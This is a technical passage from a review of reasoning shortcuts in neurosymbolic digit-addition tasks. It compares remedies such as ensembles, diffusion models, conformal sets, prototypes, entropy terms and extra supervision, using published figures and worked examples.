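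Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble of this kind reaches the greatest uncertainty compatible with correct answers. The ensemble may need as many members as there are perfect readings, which would be 36 for MNIST-EvenOdd. They used five to ten members, and training time grows in proportion to the number. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 0.69 to 0.37 on familiar pairs and from 0.87 to 0.38 on unseen ones, but the calibration error for familiar sums rose from 0.02 to 0.09. On the driving task, the calibration error for symbols fell from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still high.

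BEARS was also highly uncertain about every digit in MNIST-Half except 0. Marconato and colleagues count this result as correct, but the sums 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 together determine the 1 as well, so uncertainty about the 1s is a false alarm. A likely cause is that the reward for disagreement applies to every image, including those whose digits the sums determine.

People can use these warnings to decide which digits to label, provided the model's doubts fall on the right ones.

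### Diffusion models: one digit at a time

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken and colleagues) obtains the dependence between digits from a single model. The method hides symbols and trains a network to fill them in. For each training pair of images, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw a pair of digits that adds up to the labelled sum, guided by the network's current probabilities.
2. Hide each digit at random, so that both, one or neither remains visible.
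3. Train the network to recover the hidden digits from the images and any visible digit, and to make the labelled sum probable.
4. Add a reward for spreading probability over different digits.

To read a new pair, the model starts with both digits hidden and reveals them one at a time. Suppose the images show a 2 and a 3. If the model reveals the first as a 4, it can take this into account and reveal the second as a 1. On another attempt, it may reveal 2 and 3. After many attempts, the model answers with the most frequent sum, and the variation in the digits across attempts shows how uncertain it is. At each step, the network treats the hidden digits as independent, which keeps the calculation manageable, but revealing them one at a time makes the final digits depend on each other.

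The reward in step 4 has a conditional version, which spreads probability only over pairs that give the labelled sum, and an unconditional version, which spreads it regardless of the sum. The table compares both with DeepProbLog and with a BEARS ensemble of DeepProbLog models. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs, with the calibration error for digits multiplied by 100.

| Task and method | Familiar sums right | Digits right | Calibration error | Unseen sums right | Calibration error, unseen pairs |
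|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 86.7 |
| MNIST-Half, BEARS | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 | 37.9 |
| MNIST-Half, diffusion, unconditional | 99.1 | 79.4 | 37.9 | 10.9 | 32.8 |
| MNIST-Half, diffusion, conditional | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 85.4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, BEARS | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 26.8 |
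| MNIST-EvenOdd, diffusion, unconditional | 97.5 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, diffusion, conditional | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

The conditional version is by far the best calibrated on both tasks. One of its two figures for unseen pairs may be a copying error, because the paper reports the same mean and standard deviation, 11.17 ± 1.35, for both tasks.

The gains in digit accuracy are harder to interpret. All three readings of MNIST-Half fit its sums perfectly, so the fit alone cannot explain a rise from 43 to 71 or 79 percent. When a model spreads its probability almost evenly, small differences determine which digit it predicts, and here they may have favoured the correct digits. BEARS hardly changed the digit accuracy. On MNIST-EvenOdd, even the best-calibrated model got almost none of the unseen sums right, so a user would know not to trust its digits but would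 have no better ones.

### When a low calibration error means little

A model that has learned nothing can also be well calibrated. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained an independent network on their odd-or-even task with the loss that rewards an even spread. The network gave every digit equal probabilities of being odd and even. Its calibration error was only 0.016, but it got 50.1 percent of the answers right, no better than guessing. This failure showed up in answer accuracy, which can be measured without digit labels.

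The same check matters for the more elaborate methods. In one implementation of the diffusion model, two of 20 runs never learned exclusive-or. In a different task, where the labels merged the digits 0 to 5 into three groups, BEARS got 67.8 percent of the labels right when its models were pushed strongly to disagree, compared with 99.7 percent under a milder setting.

For tasks whose shortcuts are one-to-one renamings, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose a remedy that requires training only one model. They apply every answer-preserving renaming to the model's probabilities and average the results. For exclusive-or, this means averaging the model's reading with its swapped version. The answers don't change, and the calibration error on the odd-or-even task fell from 0.539 to 0.013. The user has to supply the renamings, so the method doesn't discover the shortcut. It also wouldn't help on MNIST-Half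 if it renamed only digits, because both shortcuts there merge digits and so aren't one-to-one.

### Sets of digits with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single reading with a set of candidates that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It works with any trained model, however badly calibrated, but it needs some labelled examples. Suppose 100 digit images have labels:

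1. For each image, compute −log of the probability the model gives to the true digit. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
2. Sort the scores and take the 91st smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, keep every digit whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order, so it falls within the first 91 with at least 90 percent probability. To keep the 90 percent guarantee for a pair of digits, each digit's set needs a 95 percent guarantee, because the two chances of failure can add up.

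When a model is confident in a shortcut, it can give the true digits almost no probability, and the threshold then has to be so high that these sets include every digit. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* reports this for DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the sets contained all 100 digit pairs. The paper's method, COCOCO, builds a second set for the sum, then removes every digit pair whose sum is not in that set and every sum that no remaining pair produces. This left about 12 pairs on average, and they included the true pair 90 percent of the time. DeepProbLog's single best reading was right 13 percent of the time. The measured 90 percent is higher than the method guarantees, which is 80 percent after the removals if each original set has a 90 percent guarantee.

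The reduction from 100 pairs to 12 came entirely from the sums. The sets for the sum contained 1.55 sums on average, so 12 pairs is nearly eight per sum. The training sums 6, 10 and 12 have similar numbers of pairs (seven, nine and seven). COCOCO was in effect listing all the ways to reach the likely sums, because the perception network provided no reliable information to narrow them down.

The guarantee for the digits therefore depends on digit labels, and the experiments set aside a fifth of the test data to provide them. With that many labels, a developer could also compute a confusion matrix and see the shortcut directly. The conformal sets also give a usable output for each new image, but their guarantee is an average over all images, so the sets for images of a rare digit could omit that digit much more than 10 percent of the time. The guarantee also stops holding when the source of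 the data changes. For example, calibration on the familiar pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd would give no guarantee for pairs that mix an even digit with an odd one.

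## What does it take to get the digits right?

Digit labels can enter a model's training by accident. The best-known case is SATNet, a neural network layer introduced in 2019 that learns logical rules from examples by searching for values that satisfy as many rules as possible. Its designers tested it on visual Sudoku, where the input is 81 MNIST images and an image of a 0 marks an empty cell. After training on 9,000 puzzles, their model solved 63.2 percent of the test boards, and it seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules of Sudoku from solved boards alone.

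In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, first presented in 2020) found that the training loss had leaked the digit labels. The loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including the cells given at the start. This is harmless when the puzzle is given as typed numbers, because the given cells pass through SATNet unchanged and are always right. In visual Sudoku, the perception network has to read the given cells, so the loss taught it which digit each image showed. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, the model solved 0 percent of both the training and test boards in all ten runs.

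Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs failed. In the two that succeeded, the network learned to read digits before it began to solve boards. A later team traced the instability partly to a bug in the code that computes gradients. Their corrected version solved 66.5 percent of boards with the leak. Without it, the network still solved none and read 11.6 percent of the given digits correctly, about the rate of guessing among nine. Since the boards were wrong too, this was a failure to learn the task rather than a reasoning shortcut.

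### Sorting the images before naming them

That team, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, recovered most of the lost performance without labels for the given digits. Their method first learns to tell the digits apart and then works out their names:

1. A network called InfoGAN sorts the unlabelled images into nine clusters by shape, with about 95 percent accuracy when it succeeds. A smaller digit reader learns to reproduce the clusters.
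2. The reader stays fixed while SATNet trains on the empty cells, whose true digits the solution provides. The loss compares every cluster with every digit and rewards the closest match, so it does not yet matter which cluster stands for which digit.
3. Once each cluster clearly matches one digit, training fixes the matches, returns to the usual loss and lets the reader change again.

In the second step, SATNet filled in only 22.3 percent of cells correctly, but that was enough to work out which digit each cluster represented. The final model solved 64.8 percent of boards and read 98.9 percent of the given digits correctly. The weak point is the clustering, because the later steps needed roughly 88 percent clustering accuracy and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell short.

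In *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) later solved 93.5 percent of the same test boards, also without labels for the given digits. Their model is a single network that updates its predictions for all 81 cells over many rounds. It has no separate symbolic layer that would need a definite digit for each image.

Clustering would also help with some of the restricted addition datasets, because it stops a network from giving two digits the same symbol. MNIST-Half then has no shortcuts left, so a network could use the sums to label its five clusters correctly. MNIST-EvenOdd still has one shortcut, and removing it requires some information about which digit is which.

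### Labelling some of the digits

The direct remedy is to label some of the images and add −log of the probability of the true digit to the loss. How much one label constrains the readings of other digits depends on the network. For example, a shared classifier can fit the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 with 60 different readings. If a label fixes the 4, the first sum fixes the 5, and six readings remain. A label for the 3 then fixes the 2 and leaves only the correct reading.

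A joint network gains much less from each label, because it can treat every combination of digits separately. Even with all 100 pairs in the training data, it would need labels for 98 of them, all but (0, 0) and (9, 9). Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of symbols, and they recommend processing the inputs separately where possible.

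For addition, processing the digits separately instead of with a joint network requires no additional labels. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all digit pairs until they had 30 models with a nearly perfect fit for each method. Between 83 and 100 percent of the joint models had learned a shortcut, depending on the method, while none of the models that processed the digits separately had.

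On MNIST-EvenOdd the network already reads each image separately, and the missing pairs cause the ambiguity. The training sums link the even digits in one chain and the odd digits in another, so in principle one labelled even digit and one labelled odd digit are enough to identify all ten. The 2023 experiments used far more labels, covering every 4 and every 9. If the 16 training combinations are equally common, that is about 3,360 of the 13,440 training images.

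These labels alone hardly helped. On a scale from 0 to 100, the digit F1 score was 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks and 21.5 for the semantic loss. Logic Tensor Networks still scored 98.1 on the sums. A model that read the 4s and 9s correctly and got those sums right would have to read every digit correctly, so Logic Tensor Networks had fitted the sums but not the labels, possibly because the researchers chose the training settings by how well the models predicted sums. A shortcut predicts sums as well as the correct reading does, so this choice gives no reason to weight the digit labels heavily.

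The labels became useful when the researchers combined them with an entropy term, which rewards the model for using all ten digits about equally often. The digit score then rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for the semantic loss. The semantic loss trains a separate network layer to predict the sum, and the researchers suspect that this extra freedom makes the remedies less effective.

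### One labelled image per digit

Andolfi and Giunchiglia got better results from ten labelled images than from thousands by building the labels into how the network classifies. Their network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a digit is the average vector of its labelled examples. To classify a new image, the network computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each prototype and applies the softmax to the negatives of these distances. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for the digit 3, 3 to the prototype for the digit 8, and much larger to all the others, the network assigns the digit 3 a probability of 0.88.

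A short calculation shows what this changes. For an image vector z and a prototype c,

−|z − c|² = −|z|² + 2z·c − |c|².

The term −|z|² is the same for every digit, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Training can change an ordinary classifier's weights freely, so the classifier can learn to read 4s as 9s. Here the weights come from the labelled images. With one labelled image per digit, each labelled image lies exactly on its own prototype, so the model cannot read it as another digit unless two prototypes coincide. A shortcut would have to place most 4s near the labelled 9 and away from the labelled 4.

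Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled image per digit removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image, provided that all images of a digit lie closest to the same prototype. This assumption is plausible for MNIST digits, which have distinctive shapes, but less so for symbols such as "obstacle", which apply to things that look very different.

They compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives digit F1 scores from 0 to 100. In pretraining, an ordinary network trains on the same ten labelled images and over 150 altered copies of them before it trains on any sums.

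| Remedy | Labelled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Digit labels | every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and digit labels | every 4 and 9 | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and digit labels | every 4 and 9 | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Pretraining | 10 and copies | 55 | 42 | 39 |
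| Prototypes | 10 | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Only prototypes worked for all three methods. They raised the share of digits read correctly from 8 to 97 percent for DeepProbLog, from 8 to 98 percent for the semantic loss and from 13 to 95 percent for Logic Tensor Networks. The pretraining row shows that the labels alone do not explain the improvement, since an ordinary network pretrained on the same ten labeled images can drift away from those labels while it trains on sums.

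Galván-López and colleagues reran prototypes with the semantic loss in 2026 and got a less stable result. Over ten runs, the models read 85.4 percent of digits correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. The test used mixed pairs that were absent from training, but this cannot explain the lower figure because the network reads each image separately. The researchers attribute the spread to runs in which the models learned shortcuts despite the prototypes.

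Their own method, Soft-PNet, keeps the prototypes and replaces the loss. For each training pair, it stores several digit pairs with the right sum and weights them by how well they match the prototypes. Suppose the sum is 10 and the stored pairs are (4, 6) and (9, 1). If the prototypes give the first image probabilities of 0.7 for 4 and 0.2 for 9, and the second image probabilities of 0.6 for 6 and 0.3 for 1, the two pairs score 0.42 and 0.06. The weights are these scores rescaled to add up to 1, which gives 0.875 and 0.125. Soft-PNet then trains the network to read the first image as a 4 with probability 0.875 and as a 9 with probability 0.125. If Soft-PNet stored every pair with the right sum and left the weights unsharpened, as in this example, the gradient with respect to the raw scores would be the same as in DeepProbLog.

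Soft-PNet read 96.4 percent of digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and got 93.0 percent of the unseen sums right. The sum accuracy is about the square of the digit accuracy, so hardly any of the correct sums can have come from misreadings that cancelled out. The same search without prototypes read only 27.3 percent of digits correctly.

Prototypes helped much less on real road scenes. For the driving task BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 symbols in each of 126 images, for a total of 2,646 labels. DeepProbLog's collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so it distinguished more scenes. But its symbol score rose only from 8 to 16 out of 100, and it still described most scenes wrongly.

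### Remedies that need no labels

Reconstruction, in which a second network redraws the images from the predicted symbols, did not prevent merged digits on MNIST-EvenOdd, although in theory it should. With a reconstruction loss, all three methods compared by Andolfi and Giunchiglia had a collapse of 0.70, meaning they used three of the ten digits, even though three symbols are too few to identify which of ten digits to draw.

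A likely explanation is that the drawing network had another source of information. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, the network receives the symbol and extra variables for handwriting style. Their proof assumes that these variables contain only style. If they also carry the shape of the digit, the network can draw a good 8 whatever symbol it receives. Reconstruction is even harder for photographs, because redrawing a pedestrian requires first separating the person from the background.

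The entropy term takes less compute, since it needs no second network. On MNIST-EvenOdd it failed for two of the three methods. For Logic Tensor Networks it lowered the collapse from 0.79 to 0.08, but the digit score reached only 55, because a network can use all ten digits and still misread them. On the driving task in the 2023 experiments, it raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4 to 48.1, less than half the gain from symbol labels, but it also raised the action score slightly, from 71.4 to 72.1.

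Smoothing keeps the network from giving too much probability to one reading of a digit. One way to smooth is to divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. If two candidate digits have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98. At a temperature of 4, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The ranking of the digits stays the same, so smoothing cannot correct the readings of a trained model. It may help during training, by slowing the fall in the probabilities of other readings.

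Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that smoothing can rule out shortcuts that put all their probability on one wrong reading, but not shortcuts that divide it among several readings, as when a joint network splits it evenly between (3, 5) and (4, 4). They list no test of smoothing on digit addition, so its effect on digit accuracy there is unknown.

Abductive learning makes its own pseudo-labels from digits that fit the known sum. If it always picks the digits closest to the network's current reading, it can reinforce early mistakes, as Bembenek and Murray's CLOSEST method did. Treating all candidates as equally close avoids this and, according to the overview, lowers the risk of a shortcut compared with other approaches. But choosing blindly among candidates can also fail, as RANDOM did on pairs of equal digits. Neither form of abduction is guaranteed to recover the true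 digits.

### Choosing which digits to label

Active learning makes good use of a small number of labels by having a person label the examples the model is least sure of. On MNIST-Half, the sums already determine the 0 and the 1, so labelling them adds nothing. A single reliable label for a 2 also determines the 3 and the 4, provided that the network assigns the same value to all images of a digit. In general, one label is enough for each group of linked digits whose values the sums don't determine.

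A model's uncertainty can show which digits to label only if the model is unsure of the digits it misnames. DeepProbLog is usually certain of its shortcut, so it is unsure mainly where the handwriting is untidy. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that using the uncertainty of shortcut-aware models leads to better choices of what to label and reduces the number of labels needed. These models can still waste labels, for example on the 1s in MNIST-Half, about which BEARS was needlessly unsure.

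### Rules written as a matrix

In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue proposed a different kind of remedy, a symbolic layer that expresses its rules as a matrix. Each row represents a rule, and each column represents an elementary statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". The network assigns each statement a degree of truth, and matrix operations compute how far each rule is broken.

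Suppose a rule requires images labelled with the sum 5 to show a 2 and a 3. If the network supports "a 2 and a 3" to degree 0.3, it breaks the rule to degree 0.7, and the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. The loss from each broken rule therefore directly penalises the reading that broke it. Takemura and Inoue argue that this prevents a network from satisfying the rules with intermediate degrees of truth.

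On MNIST-Half, the method read 41.1 percent of digits correctly after training on the original four sums, no more than a model would get from the 0s and 1s alone. Including 0 + 2 = 2 in the training data raised this to 68.3 percent, and also including 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 raised it to 99.5 percent. NeurASP with listed digit pairs gained even more from 0 + 2 = 2, so the improvement came from the extra sums, which other methods could use too.

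The rules as printed also make the first result hard to interpret. Under them, a sum of 5 means a 2 and a 3 in that order, and a sum of 6 means a 2 and a 4. Every other pair with those sums would break the rules, so they amount to digit labels. If the experiment used these rules, no wrong reading would satisfy them, and the score of 41.1 percent would show that training failed. If it allowed every pair with the right sum, the score would be consistent with a shortcut.

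The method looked stronger in a test without addition. The models trained on labels for every digit except 6, plus the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never reading a turned image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss read none of the 6s correctly. The matrix method read 92.3 percent correctly, and DeepStochLog read 97.7 percent.

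### Asking for more than the sum

Training on several answers at once can remove wrong readings without any digit labels. A reading then has to give the right answer to every question. The training pairs 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 show how much each extra question contributes for a shared classifier:

| Answers in the training data | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
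| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the sum is 9 and the first digit is not the larger, the first digit can be anything from 0 to 4, which gives five readings. If the sum is 5 and the first digit is larger, it must be 3, 4 or 5, which gives three. The two pairs have no digit in common, so the total is 5 × 3 = 15.

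The product is more informative. Two numbers with the sum 9 and the product 20 are the solutions of

t² − 9t + 20 = 0, or (t − 4)(t − 5) = 0,

so one of them is 4 and the other is 5. The equation does not say which comes first. The network can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and independently 3 as 2 and 2 as 3, so four readings remain. The overview by Marconato and colleagues states that only the correct reading gives both the right sums and the right products here, but this overlooks the swaps. Adding the comparison removes them.

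Adding the product also helps a joint network, but not enough. With all 100 pairs in the data, the network can still swap the two digits in any of the 90 pairs whose digits differ, which leaves 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, perfect readings, compared with about 10⁷⁸ for the sum alone. For either network, subtraction would be a better task to combine with addition. The sum plus the difference is twice the first digit, so the two answers determine both digits of every pair.

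In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models on sums and products of the three pairs in MNIST-AddMul, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The products alone don't determine how a model reads the 2, because it appears only in 0 × 2, and 0 times any digit is 0. The models trained on products with the semantic loss and with Logic Tensor Networks never read the 2 correctly. The sums alone allow one wrong reading, in which both 0 and 2 are read as 1, but the product for (0, 2) would then be 1 instead of 0. Training on both tasks therefore leaves only the correct reading. The table shows digit F1 scores over ten runs.

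| Training answers | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

This is the clearest success on an addition task among remedies that use no digit labels, but someone has to supply the extra answer for every pair. A person who works out the product by looking at the images has already read the digits, so the method saves work only where the extra answers come from somewhere else, such as existing records. Other tasks may also lack a natural second question that tells the symbols apart.

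### Pretrained models as a source of symbols

Large vision and language models have seen many images with descriptions, so the name "4" has a meaning for them before they see any sums. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest that such models could supply symbol labels in place of people. They also warn that these labels can be noisy, citing Debole and colleagues (2025), and that the models make mistakes even on basic visual concepts, citing Wüst and colleagues (2025).

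Whether those mistakes matter depends on their pattern. The sums of even digits in MNIST-EvenOdd allow six readings of those digits, one for each value from 4 to 9 assigned to the 4. Suppose a pretrained model labels 60 percent of the 4s correctly and scatters its errors over the other digits. Given enough of these labels, the correct reading would still fit them best, and the sums would then determine the other even digits. Training could produce a digit reader far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

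Now suppose the model labels most 4s as 9s, which look similar. The labels would favour the reading in which 4 is 9, 6 is 1 and 8 is 3, the same shortcut that DeepProbLog often learned by itself. The training sums would all still be correct, so they would not reveal the mistake. A developer who uses a pretrained model for labels therefore needs to know which symbols it confuses, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

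Starting from a pretrained model has a different weakness, because later training on sums can undo the pretraining. The networks that Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained on ten digits and altered copies of them ended up reading only 33 to 64 percent of digits correctly. A model pretrained on far more data would start out more accurate, but training on sums from restricted data would still do nothing to preserve that accuracy. Freezing the perception network prevents this drift and keeps the network from learning a shortcut, but it also prevents training on sums from correcting the network's mistakes.
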